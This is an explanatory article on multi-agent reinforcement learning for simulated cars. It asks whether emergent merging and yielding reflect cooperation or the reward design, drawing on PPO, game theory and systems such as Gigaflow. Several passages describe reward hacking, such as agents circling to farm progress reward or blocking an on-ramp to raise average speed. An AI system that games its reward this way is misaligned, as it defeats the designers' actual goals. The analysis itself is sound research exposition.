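# Does reward maximisation in simulated multi-agent driving produce cooperation or exploit the reward design?

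## Driving as a game between learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get high rewards more often. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several programs that share a world and affect one another's results. Researchers use it to train simulated cars, both to develop control software for real automated vehicles and to fill test simulations with traffic that reacts. Training happens in simulation because the method needs far more driving than anyone could safely collect on real roads.

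Cars trained in this way often learn to merge, yield and take turns, in some systems without any rule or reward for doing so. This behaviour may be cooperation, or it may only be a good fit to the reward that the designers wrote. Distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of what the training maximises.

### The learning loop

Here, a driver is the program that controls one simulated car. At every time step, typically a tenth of a second, the driver receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained such a network on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The observation lists the car's own speed, its next two waypoints, and, within 100 metres, the positions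 and speeds of the nearest 63 objects and the positions of the nearest 200 pieces of road. Each action combines one of 7 accelerations with one of 13 steering angles. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and a crash with another vehicle subtracts an amount that grows with speed.

Training alternates between two phases (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*). First the drivers collect a batch of experience, each item recording an observation, an action and the reward that followed. Then the algorithm changes the network so that actions leading to higher rewards become more probable, and the drivers collect the next batch with the changed policy. One of the Tartu networks trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

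The reward at one step is a poor guide by itself, since braking now may only pay off several seconds later. Training therefore maximises the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The experiments in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) set γ to 0.99. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

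Suppose a driver at a junction can go at once and reach its waypoint in two seconds, or yield to another car and reach it in five. With a discount factor of 0.99, the waypoint reward of 0.25 is worth about 0.20 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so yielding loses about 0.05. Under the heaviest collision penalty in the Tartu set-up, a crash at 10 metres per second is penalised by 2. Counting only these two terms, yielding gives the higher expected return once the chance of a crash passes 2 or 3 per cent, regardless of how long going first would delay the other car.

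The usual algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each recorded action, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a learned forecast for that situation. It makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Large changes based on one batch are risky because the batch describes what happened under the old policy. PPO therefore compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while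 the same method without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39. PPO makes learning steadier, but it works the same way whatever the reward measures.

### Self-play with one network

In self-play, copies of the policy being trained also control the other drivers. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Sisask and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form for driving, in which every driver samples its actions from one shared policy based on its own observation. A single network can drive all 32 cars in a scene, and the cars still behave differently because they have different positions and destinations. The drivers have no access to one another's plans, but the network trains on all their experience, so it learns about a merge from both the car joining the road and the car already on it. To vary the traffic, Sisask and colleagues draw the weights on most reward terms at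 random for each driver, so some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else while others largely ignore them. They took this method from Gigaflow, a larger self-play system by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*), in which each driver's goals and weights are hidden from the others.

Drivers can share one network and still be trained on separate rewards. The update that Konstantinidis and colleagues write out weights each action by its own advantage, and when each driver has a separate reward, that advantage normally comes from the acting driver's reward alone. If one car's courtesy saves another car three seconds, the saving raises the second car's return and reinforces whatever the second car was doing. The courteous action gets no credit unless the favour somehow benefits the first car later in the same drive. *CoPark* (Wei,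 Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains cars to park in a busy lot, writes its training objective as the sum of all the vehicles' returns, but this should not be taken to mean that each car is rewarded for helping the others.

Self-play also means that the partners change as fast as the learner does. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that this automatically creates a curriculum, because traffic becomes more demanding as the policy improves. They also warn that every driver's learning alters the environment for all the others, which makes convergence difficult and can cause oscillations.

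### States, observations and one reward per driver

This kind of world is formally called a partially observable stochastic game, or Markov game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces stochastic games to a 1953 paper by Shapley. For driving, the components are as follows.

- The state holds everything that is true of the traffic at one moment: positions, headings, speeds, the colour of the lights.
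- Each driver has its own observation, which covers only part of the state. In *CoPark* a car observes its eight nearest neighbours. The Tartu drivers cannot observe how much grip their own tyres have.
- Each driver has a set of actions, and a transition rule turns the current state and everyone's actions together into the next state.
- Each driver i has a reward function Rᵢ, which may depend on what all the drivers do.

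Driver i's expected return, usually written Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), depends on the policies of all n drivers, including its own policy πᵢ. A policy can therefore be best only relative to the other drivers' policies. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines a best response as a policy that maximises a driver's own expected return given the policies of everyone else.

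The labels in this literature are not always consistent. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, call the game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, although they give each driver its own reward. Elsewhere that name usually means a team with a single reward, so the reward function is a better guide than the label to whether the drivers form a team.

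### Why interests partly agree and partly conflict

Driving with separate rewards is a general-sum game, meaning that the rewards need not add up to a fixed total and an outcome can be good or bad for everyone at once. In a zero-sum game such as chess, by contrast, one side's gain is the other's loss, and in a pure team game everyone receives the same reward. The earlier junction example becomes a general-sum game when both cars are learning. Each pair of numbers gives car A's return and then car B's, assuming for simplicity that if both cars wait, neither ever gets through.

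| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | −2, −2 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| Car A waits | 0.15, 0.20 | 0, 0 |

Both cars do badly in a crash or a stand-off, so they share an interest in avoiding either. They conflict over who goes first, but the gain from going first is small compared with the loss from a crash. Stand-offs sometimes occurred when Sisask and colleagues tested their policy among cars that followed other rules. The car using their policy would pull out to pass a vehicle while another approached, then both cars would brake and neither would do anything to resolve the situation.

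A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no driver can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. The table has two equilibria that involve no randomness. In one, A goes and B waits, since A would do worse by waiting and B would crash by going. In the other, the roles are reversed. Rahmani and colleagues use this case, "I yield, you go" and its reverse, as an example of the equilibrium selection problem, in which something outside the payoffs, such as a convention or a rule of precedence, has to settle which equilibrium occurs. In self-play, two copies of one network that receive identical observations assign identical probabilities to their actions, so any order between them must come from chance or from a difference in what they observe, such as one car being nearer or approaching from the right.

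An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. At a congested junction where every car pushes in before its exit is clear, a single driver who hangs back loses their place without easing the jam. No driver gains by changing alone, yet all of them would get home sooner if they all held back. Zhang and colleagues make the general point by distinguishing equilibria from Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no one can do better without someone else doing worse. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because each agent is adapting to others that are still learning.

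### Private, shared and mixed rewards

The designers decide what goes into each Rᵢ, and that choice largely determines which behaviour the training reinforces. A private reward depends only on what happens to the driver who receives it. The Tartu reward is private. It adds reward for reaching waypoints, keeping near the lane centre, pointing along the road and moving at a reasonable speed, and subtracts it for collisions, leaving the road, red lights and harsh acceleration. It does not include other cars' progress. The collision term links the drivers, but only through each driver's own penalty.

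A shared reward is a single number given to all drivers. On a motorway, it might be the average speed of every car, so a driver's reward rises whenever the average does, even if its own car slows down to make that happen.

Between these lies the mixed reward, a weighted sum of a driver's own reward and the rewards of others. One simple version is

(1 − w) × own reward + w × average reward of the others,

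where w runs from 0, which is purely private, to 1, which ignores the driver's own interests altogether. A driver on a main road might, for instance, receive its own speed plus some fraction of the speed of the car trying to join.

Suppose the main-road driver loses 2 points by easing off to let the other car join, and the joining car gains 5. Under a private reward the manoeuvre scores −2, so training discourages it. A shared reward that averages the two cars gives +1.5. The mixed reward, which gives the other car's points a weight of w, scores it at −2(1 − w) + 5w, which is positive when w exceeds two sevenths, or about 0.29. The traffic situation and the car's movement are the same in all three cases. Under any of these rewards, a driver may also find ways to raise its score that defeat the designers' purpose. This is reward exploitation, which researchers usually call reward hacking.

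### What the simulators leave out

A policy can only respond to what its simulator contains. Five simulators recur in this research, and they simplify the road in different ways.

- Flow connects reinforcement learning to the traffic simulator SUMO and represents whole road networks of cars that follow one another by formula; it leaves out sensor images and most of the detail of how a vehicle handles.
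- MetaDrive builds roads procedurally or imports recorded ones and describes the surroundings to each driver as a list of numbers, giving up fine visual detail for speed.
- CARLA renders three-dimensional streets with weather, pedestrians, cameras and laser scanners, but its background cars follow fixed rules, and the rendering makes large-scale training slow.
- Waymax represents traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo as boxes moving on a map; it leaves out raw sensor data, and background cars that replay their recordings do not react to anyone.
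- PufferDrive also represents cars as boxes, on Waymo scenes or CARLA's maps, and at version 2.0 it left out overpasses and still had traffic lights on its list of future work.

The Waymo scenes in PufferDrive last nine seconds, or 90 steps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) explains that each driver starts where a recorded road user started and has that road user's last recorded position as its goal. Road users are represented by boxes from the output of a perception system, so drivers don't have to identify them from images. Omitting such tasks makes the simulator fast. In *PufferDrive 2.0*, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that it runs 300,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. They also report that drivers need about four minutes of training to reach 80 per cent of their goals, compared with about 48 hours in Nocturne,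 an earlier simulator from the same line of work.

In early experiments with PufferDrive, Sisask and colleagues found that their cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, because the simulator had no limit on tyre friction. They added one, and a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide.

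## What a rising reward shows and what counts as cooperation

Researchers who train simulated drivers usually plot the average return of all the cars over the course of training. A rising curve shows that the policies are earning more reward, but not how. In traffic, there are at least six ways to do so.

- Each driver handles its own car better. It holds its lane, slows for bends and reaches more waypoints, as it would on an empty road.
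- Drivers crash less, perhaps only because they all creep along or keep stopping.
- Drivers coordinate. One goes, the other waits, and both get through sooner than they would after a stand-off.
- Some drivers dominate others. Cars on the main road never give way, and what they gain outweighs what the waiting cars lose.
- Drivers give something up so that others can gain more, which is costly cooperation.
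- Drivers find a loophole. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, illustrate a common one, in which an agent moves in circles to collect the reward for progress again and again and never reaches its goal.

Research on multi-agent learning nonetheless often uses total reward to measure cooperation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) does so explicitly, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) says that collective return clearly indicates how well agents coordinate. This measure is reasonable for the games in those papers, which are social dilemmas. When every agent in such a game makes the choice that is best for itself, all of them end up worse off than they could be. If total reward can rise only when agents stop making that choice, a rise is good evidence that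 they have stopped.

A rising reward is weaker evidence of cooperation when agents can do well alone. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a reward for each soup they deliver. The study counted how often one player's action made a useful action by the other possible, such as leaving an onion on a counter for the other to cook. Across teams of humans and trained agents, the correlation between this count and the reward was 0.81 in a kitchen where neither player could finish a soup alone, but 0.19 in a kitchen where either player could. In the second kitchen, agents trained with two different methods each earned 120 points when playing with copies of themselves, but one method produced about ten useful handovers per game and the other fewer than two. Driving is mostly like the second kitchen, since a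 car can cover much of its route without anyone's help.

### Coordination and costly cooperation

Coordination means choosing compatible actions when every driver gains from doing so. Costly cooperation means accepting a private loss that brings others a larger gain. To decide which of them a helpful action is, hold the other drivers' policies fixed and compare the action with the best alternative the driver had. Write ΔJ(own) for the change in the driver's own expected return when it helps instead of taking that alternative, and ΔJ(others) for the total change in everyone else's. Then

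- in coordination, ΔJ(own) ≥ 0;
- in costly cooperation, ΔJ(own) < 0, and ΔJ(others) is larger than the driver's loss.

The returns in this comparison must be calculated from private rewards. A driver trained on a mixed reward may lose time by letting another car in and still increase its mixed reward. If returns were calculated from the mixed reward, cooperation that requires a sacrifice would be ruled out by definition, because a perfectly trained driver never gives up any of that reward.

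Game theory has a standard example of each problem, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) compares the two. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting, whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice for everyone as long as the others cooperate too, and the only risk is that they may not. A driver in a stag hunt therefore needs to know what the others will do, but in a prisoner's dilemma a driver who knows this can still gain by defecting.

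People confuse coordination with costly cooperation partly because the movement is the same in both, with one car slowing down and another going through. The driver that slows also gets less than it would have liked, which looks like a sacrifice even when all its other options were worse. The cost may also be temporary. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that when an act has an immediate cost, whether it is mutually beneficial or truly costly depends on the explanation, since the benefit may come back later.

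Failures are similarly ambiguous. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one that comes from incompatible choices rather than from one agent's inability to act well by itself. They concede that accumulated reward, which they use to detect failures, cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. When two cars collide at a merge, both may be competent but have clashing expectations, or one may have braked too late.

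### Proxy reward and true objective

The true objective is what the designers want from the traffic, for instance that everyone arrives safely and without long delays. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity they train on instead. The two differ most easily when the proxy omits something the designers want. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that counts progress but leaves out the passengers' experience. Such a reward doesn't penalise discomfort, so the car may learn to accelerate and brake hard.

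Reward exploitation means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal and somewhat narrower definition. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human-like driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, does worse on the true reward R than the base policy did:

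J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

In their traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is to keep everyone's total commuting time low. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but training on average speed produced cars that block a motorway on-ramp. The correlation held only for the kind of driving the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy.

Requiring a reward to correlate with the true one rules out cases where the designers trained on something irrelevant. The threshold is also useful, because a mediocre policy isn't necessarily exploiting the reward. But it excludes a policy that collects a good deal of unearned reward and still drives slightly better than the base policy, and most engineers would want to know about such a policy too.

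To check directly for loopholes in a reward, Knox and colleagues propose taking a recorded drive that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computing the return of both versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If it scores lower, the driver more likely hasn't learned well enough. The check is harder to apply with many drivers, because someone has to work out how the other cars would have reacted to the edited drive.

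Exploitation is not the opposite of coordination. Several cars can coordinate perfectly well on a loophole.

### Two cars at a narrow gap

Two cars approach a gap wide enough for one, and each either goes or yields. As before, each pair of numbers gives car A's return and then car B's.

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0.6 |
| Car A yields | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0 |

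This is a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. As at the earlier junction, a car does best by yielding to one that goes, so neither car can cooperate by giving up reward within a single meeting.

If the same two cars meet many times, they might take turns, so that each averages (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. Or car A might always go and car B always yield, so that A averages 1 and B averages 0.6. The mean reward per car is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

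In another equilibrium, both cars randomise between going and yielding. If B goes with probability p, A's expected reward is −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p from going and 0.6p from yielding. These are equal at p = 1/11.6, or about 0.086. By symmetry, A goes with the same probability. Each car then earns about 0.05 per meeting. Both yield in 84 per cent of meetings, which leaves them deadlocked, and they crash in fewer than 1 per cent. Doubling the crash penalty to −20 makes crashes rarer but raises the share of deadlocks to 91 per cent. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes a related problem for real vehicles, which can freeze if they yield to every pedestrian.

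Coordination may also account for only a small part of a rising reward curve. Two untrained cars that each go half the time average −2.1. If both learn never to go, the average rises to 0, although neither car ever passes the gap. Learning who goes first adds the remaining 0.8. So more than 70 per cent of the improvement comes from avoiding crashes, and the rest could equally be turn-taking or dominance.

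### Telling the causes apart

Reporting outcomes for each driver as well as the average would distinguish permanent dominance (1 and 0.6) from turn-taking (0.8 and 0.8) at the gap, which have the same average. When copies of one network drive all the cars, though, comparing individual cars makes little sense. It is more useful to compare roles, such as main road and side road, or cars already on a motorway and cars waiting to join.

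Even equal shares don't show that agents are taking turns. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of two to ten simple learning agents that competed repeatedly for a prize worth most to an agent that reached it alone. Two agents acting at random captured 82 per cent of the available reward, and the one with fewer wins had 97 per cent as many as the other. On a score where perfect rotation gets 1, random play got 0.49 and the trained agents got 0.32. With five agents, the trained ones scored 0.06, against 0.24 for random play, though their rewards remained almost equal. This is one game with very basic learners, but in the gap, too, the order of events matters and a score means little unless it is compared with what chance alone would produce.

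A second remedy is to measure things that the reward leaves out. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the share of simulated cars that reached their goals, successes minus failures per unit of time, and the number of critical failures such as crashes. They needed the second measure because nearly all the cars can succeed by driving very slowly.

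*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) shows most clearly how much such measures add. It compared training methods in pairs, using teams of agents that had to divide up tasks spread over a map. In 121 pairs the returns were within 1 per cent of each other, but in about a quarter of those, one team had at least twice as many conflicts, where two or more agents picked the same task. A low conflict count can also be misleading. In a simulated warehouse, a team trained with one method almost never had a movement blocked, but it was mostly inactive and delivered only 0.12 shelves per run. A team trained with another method was blocked fourteen times as often and delivered 2.7. Similarly, a traffic simulation could have no crashes because the cars are barely moving. Extra measures also catch only the problems that somebody thought to measure.

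Removing a cue can show what a behaviour depends on. If two cars let the nearer one through the gap first, hiding that distance should bring back deadlocks or crashes. Hiding a stop line would show whether a driver brakes because of the line or something else nearby. Hiding a cue from a finished policy shows whether that policy uses it, though the unfamiliar input may also disrupt its driving in other ways. Training a new policy without the cue shows whether drivers can learn the behaviour by another route. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained agents with and without a record of who had won the previous round. In groups of up to five, the record made almost no difference to the rotation score, which suggests that the agents weren't using it to decide whose turn it was.

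Researchers can do the same with terms in the reward. Cardei and colleagues added a penalty for agents that lost a conflict and retrained three methods. Conflicts fell by 22, 12 and 4 per cent, while the task return changed by less than 0.4 per cent in every case. The penalty therefore affected how the agents coordinated, by an amount that depended heavily on the learning method, but this was barely visible in the task return. For driving, researchers could remove a term, such as a bonus for leaving space, and see whether drivers still yield after retraining. If they do, they didn't need the bonus, but the experiment wouldn't show whether they yield to their own disadvantage.

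Changing a partner's behaviour tests whether a driver responds to the other car or merely acts out of habit. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has a stand-off at a T-junction where the other car is either committed to going or ready to brake, and the model has to work out which. Always proceeding leads to collisions with the committed cars, and always stopping ends in deadlock. Biswas and colleagues did something comparable in the kitchen with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter. Agents from two of the four training methods never took the onions, and the others ignored at least three quarters of the offers. An agent may fail to respond because it has never met such a partner rather than because responding would lower its reward, so a poor result is hard to interpret on its own.

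Cross-play goes further by pairing a policy with partners that were trained separately. Suppose the gap is on a hill. One pair of cars has learned that the car coming uphill goes first, and another pair has learned the reverse. Each pair averages 0.8 when its members drive with each other. If the pairs swap partners, either both cars go and get −10 or both yield and get 0, depending on which driver is coming uphill. The average drops to −5, although no driver has become more selfish. A low cross-play score therefore shows that drivers rely on a convention that their new partners don't share. A high score shows that the behaviour is compatible with more partners, which is valuable, but a purely self-interested driver could achieve it too.

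To test whether a driver cooperates when doing so lowers its own reward, researchers could have it pass a side street where another car is stuck until somebody leaves it a space. There is no risk of a crash and the two will not meet again, so the driver gains nothing by stopping. The researchers can then vary the delay to the driver and the benefit to the stuck car. A driver that begins to stop once the benefit is four times the delay behaves as if it gave the other car's reward a weight of 0.2 and its own a weight of 0.8. The test also needs a control in which stopping helps nobody, such as a parked car in the same side street. A driver that also stops for the parked car is probably just cautious.

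Biologists have another test for cooperation that requires a sacrifice, and it would also work for simulated traffic. In *Microbial Primer*, West and Griffin (2024) describe growing bacteria that release a useful substance and bacteria that don't, both separately and mixed together. If releasing the substance is cooperative, the producers grow better when the two strains are apart, but the non-producers grow better when they are mixed, because they benefit from the substance without making it. Yielding at the gap fails this test because yielders do better both apart and in an even mixture. In separate groups, cars that always yield earn 0 per meeting and cars that always go earn −10. In an even mixture, the yielders average 0.3 and the others −4.5. Going earns more than yielding only when fewer than about 9 per cent of the cars go.

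### Whether the cause matters

One might object that this analysis looks for motives, which a neural network doesn't have. On this view, if the cars merge smoothly and nobody waits long, they are cooperating, and how they came to do so doesn't matter to anyone on the road.

The point about motives is right, and biologists define cooperation without them. But West and Griffin still don't count every helpful behaviour as cooperation. They require that natural selection favours the behaviour at least partly because it benefits the other individual. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but it isn't cooperation because the benefit to beetles doesn't explain why elephants produce it. In a trained driver, the training update plays the role of selection, so by analogy a behaviour is cooperative only if the other car's benefit helped to reinforce it. Whether yielding at the gap meets this test is not entirely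 clear. Car A learns to yield because yielding avoids a crash, and B's gain never enters A's private reward. Yet yielding only benefits A when B goes, and B goes because B gains by it. Other definitions are broader. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* lists one that requires only that individuals act to achieve a shared goal, which coordination could easily meet.

How we define cooperation matters less than what causes the behaviour, because different causes predict different behaviour in situations the drivers haven't met. Two cars that share the gap equally may be remembering whose turn it is, or they may be following the rule that the nearer car goes, with each car nearer half the time. If a change to the road layout makes car A nearer every time, cars that remember turns should keep alternating, but under the nearer-car rule A will always go first. Likewise,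 two drivers could have identical records in ordinary traffic, but one that learned to yield purely from the crash penalty has no reason to stop for the car stuck in the side street, while one trained on a mixed reward may well stop.

Peng and colleagues found some evidence of this sort in driving. They trained cars on private rewards with 40 vehicles at a roundabout and 30 at a junction, then changed the number of vehicles. The cars did worse in sparse traffic than in dense traffic. If the reward had risen during training only because the cars handled better and were more cautious in general, they should have found emptier roads easier. Part of what they learned seems to have been specific to the traffic density they trained in.

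The objection holds if two causes lead to the same behaviour in every situation the cars will ever face, because it then makes no practical difference which cause produced it. Showing that they do would still require testing the cars well outside the traffic they trained in.

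## How merging and yielding emerge from private rewards

A driver trained on a private reward learns to yield only where yielding raises its own return. This happens in more of ordinary traffic than one might expect, because waiting a few seconds lowers the return slightly and crashing lowers it a lot. Both cars usually receive the crash penalty, whoever caused the crash, so even a driver with right of way gains by avoiding a collision. Since 2020 several groups have trained drivers on such rewards and found that they keep to lanes, stop at lights and merge through bottlenecks. These experiments are the strongest evidence that self-interest is enough to produce cooperative driving.

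### Road rules that nobody wrote into the reward

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained small groups of cars on a reward with four parts. A car gains 1 for reaching its destination. It loses 1 the first time it hits something or leaves the road, and a collision also ends its drive. It loses a little for abrupt changes in its actions and, at every step, an amount proportional to the distance still to go, which penalises slow progress. Each of these two smaller penalties can total at most 1 over a whole drive. The reward has no term for lanes, traffic lights or the order in which cars reach a junction. When two cars collide, both lose the same amount.

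Each car senses its surroundings through a simulated laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object along a set of rays up to 50 metres long. Pal and colleagues deleted a random share of the rays at every step to imitate poor visibility.

In the traffic-light experiment, each car drove straight across a four-way junction and controlled only its acceleration. The network received the light's state as one of three numbers, with no indication of which meant stop and no penalty for ignoring the light. The cars still learned to stop on one number and go on another, and the researchers had to watch the trained policies to find out which number meant red. A car trained alone did not need the light. Cars disobeyed the light less often when they were trained in denser traffic or had noisier scanners.

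Private interest explains both effects. A lone driver has nobody to hit, and a driver with a clear view can spot a gap and cross on red safely. When the scanner misses some cars, crossing on red becomes risky. The light is then a good indication of whether anyone is coming, provided the other drivers use it too. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal assigns roles and no driver gains by departing from its role while the others keep to theirs. In the earlier junction game, the light would determine who goes first.

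Lanes appeared in a version where drivers also chose their path across the junction. When there were few cars, drivers circled the middle like a roundabout, and when there were eight, they kept to the right in two lanes. Deleting a quarter or half of the sensor rays made drivers follow lanes more consistently, but training converged poorly when three quarters were deleted. Noise encourages drivers to rely on a convention, but only if they can still perceive enough to learn one.

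Pal and colleagues count seven such behaviours. On a junction copied from a real map, cars kept a safe following distance about 98 per cent of the time, compared with over 99 per cent for human drivers in recorded data. When each car could send one bit to the car behind, the bit carried more information about the sender's heading as the scanners got noisier. Cars also respected right of way, with the first to arrive leaving first, about 85 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because a car that arrives well before another will normally leave first even if neither pays attention to the order. The figure rose during training, so the drivers probably learned some of this behaviour.

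This is an imperfect test of self-interest because Pal and colleagues state their objective as the sum of all the drivers' returns, and during training the learned forecast of future reward uses every driver's observations. Each driver's reward still counts only its own trip and crashes, so drivers didn't necessarily earn anything by helping others. Gigaflow is a cleaner and far larger test.

### A trillion steps of self-play

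In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put up to 150 drivers in each simulated world and ran 38,400 worlds at once. The maps are eight CARLA road networks, stretched, sheared and flipped into 128 variants. One policy network controls everything from pedestrians to large vehicles, and its inputs include the size and handling of the agent it controls. A full run covers a trillion steps and 1.6 billion kilometres, and takes less than ten days on eight graphics processors. That amounts to about 9,500 years of driving, compared with 630 years for the Tartu network.

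Each driver maximises its own return. It observes the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not their destinations. Its reward has ten terms.

| Term | What the driver gains or loses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Gains 1 at each waypoint, and at the final goal if it arrives below 3 m/s | Fixed; must come within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | Loses the weight plus 0.1 for each m/s of its own speed | 0 to 3 |
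| Leaving the road | Loses the weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Loses the weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk it exceeds | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Loses for driving against the lane, gains slightly for staying parallel to it | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centre | Loses for straying from its preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Speed | Gains while moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 per second |
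| Reversing | Loses while moving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Stop line | Loses the weight for crossing on red | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Loses while moving or accelerating | 0.000025 per second |

No term depends on another driver's progress, and none rewards leaving a gap or keeping a junction clear. Where the table gives a range, each driver draws its own hidden weight at random at the start of an episode. Some drivers are therefore likely to run red lights, a few will drive against the traffic, and the rest have to judge from a car's movement whether it will brake. Even a driver with a collision weight of zero loses 1 unit of reward in a crash at 10 metres per second, as much as it gains by reaching a goal.

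With these values, a driver loses little reward by yielding. Gigaflow discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If a driver close to its goal waits three seconds, it loses about 0.01 through discounting and a little under 0.01 in speed reward. The penalty for a collision at 5 metres per second is 2 for a driver with a middling weight. Yielding therefore gives a higher expected reward once going first would add about one percentage point to the chance of a crash. The penalty does not depend on fault, so the same calculation applies to a driver on the main road and to one trying to join it.

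### The bottleneck test

To find out when merging appears, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested policies from different stages of training on a highway where an accident blocked every lane but one. The same policy drove all the cars, and a car succeeded if it got past the blockage. They ran the test 100 times.

After 100 million steps of training, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward, avoided collisions and sometimes changed lanes, but only the cars on the right, where the road was open, got through. Cars began to merge at around 5 billion steps, although those in the leftmost lane usually failed. At 10 billion, the leftmost cars sometimes succeeded. At 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, every car got through reliably and without incident. A harder layout, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic into one without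 traffic lights, took the full trillion steps of training.

By the billion-step stage the cars had stopped crashing, which must have raised their average reward a great deal, but the open lane dominated, and cars in the blocked lanes stayed stuck. Getting every car through took a hundred times as much experience. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report success by starting position, so their result rules out a final policy that permanently excludes one group of cars. It doesn't show who waits for whom, because cars in the blocked lanes would also count as successes if they sat there until the open lane had emptied. The researchers do report zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes alternate, in the training traffic.

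They also tested how the policy responds to a partner by changing only whether a scripted car carried on at constant speed or did something else. When an oncoming car yielded, the Gigaflow driver turned left across its path, and when the oncoming car kept going, the driver waited. It made a three-point turn if oncoming traffic stopped for it and otherwise drove round the block. The drivers are plainly responding to one another, exactly as self-interested drivers should in the junction game.

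### How minimal the reward is

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they trained these drivers with a "minimalistic reward function". That description is fair as far as courtesy goes, but their appendix explains several choices that give drivers an incentive to be patient, some of them outside the reward function.

In training, no red light lasts longer than 10 seconds. The researchers set this limit deliberately, because discounting makes drivers impatient. A driver at a red light can wait, which postpones its goal, or cross at once and pay the stop-line penalty. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and lies just beyond the junction, and that nobody is coming. If γ is the discount factor per 0.3-second step, a wait of t seconds costs

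1 − γ^(t/0.3)

| Discount factor | Cost of a 10-second wait | Cost of a 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, for illustration | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 0.999, as in Gigaflow | 0.03 | 0.18 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to make the driver wait up to about 21 seconds at a light. The same driver, with the same reward, could therefore stop at a 10-second light and run a 60-second one.

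Gigaflow discounts future rewards much less steeply, and a penalty of 0.5 would deter a driver from running the light whether the wait was 10 seconds or 60. But the stop-line weight varies from 0 to 1. Including the missed speed reward, a driver loses about 0.06 by waiting 10 seconds and 0.32 by waiting 60. Since the weights are spread evenly over their range, about 6 per cent of drivers would gain more reward by running the light than by waiting 10 seconds, and almost a third would if the wait were 60. The cap on how long lights stay red therefore accounts for much of the compliance that one might otherwise credit to the penalty.

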